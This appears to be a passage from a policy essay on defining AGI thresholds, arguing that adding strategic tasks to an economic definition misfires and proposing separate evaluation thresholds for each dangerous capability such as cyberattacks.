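The first two thresholds in the table are the most useful for preventing harm, because regulators can apply them before a model reaches the public. They also work well together. Regulators can use compute to identify the models that need careful testing, then use the tests to find out which of those models are dangerous.

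### Adding "strategically valuable" tasks

Open Philanthropy's 2023 essay contest was about AI that could do nearly all "economically and strategically valuable tasks". Adding "strategically" seems like a simple way to fix a purely economic definition, since it covers military planning, espionage and other work that is far more important than its pay reflects.

Adding strategic tasks to a list of economic ones does not correct the threshold's mistakes if AI only has to do a large share of the combined list. If the list has 95 economic tasks and five strategic ones, and the threshold is 90%, a system that can do all five strategic tasks and 60 of the economic ones scores 65% and fails, although it may be extremely dangerous, while a system that can do 90 economic tasks and no strategic ones passes.

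Giving the strategic tasks more weight would help, but somebody would have to choose the weights without a wage bill as a guide. Intelligence agencies, for example, do not publish what they would pay for a way into a rival's power grid. Testing many strategic tasks in public would also reveal how to do them.

Replacing "and" with "or" would do more. Under Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI, surveillance or weapons alone could already be enough. But if any one strategic skill were enough for AGI, GPT-6 Astra might qualify through hacking alone. The word "general" would then mean very little, and someone told that AGI had arrived would not know whether to expect job losses or cyberattacks.

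A better solution is to keep the economic definition unchanged and set a separate threshold for each dangerous skill, with its own test and date. An official who protects power grids could then have acted on Astra's cyber rating in September 2026 without waiting for labour economists to agree on what counts as "most" work.
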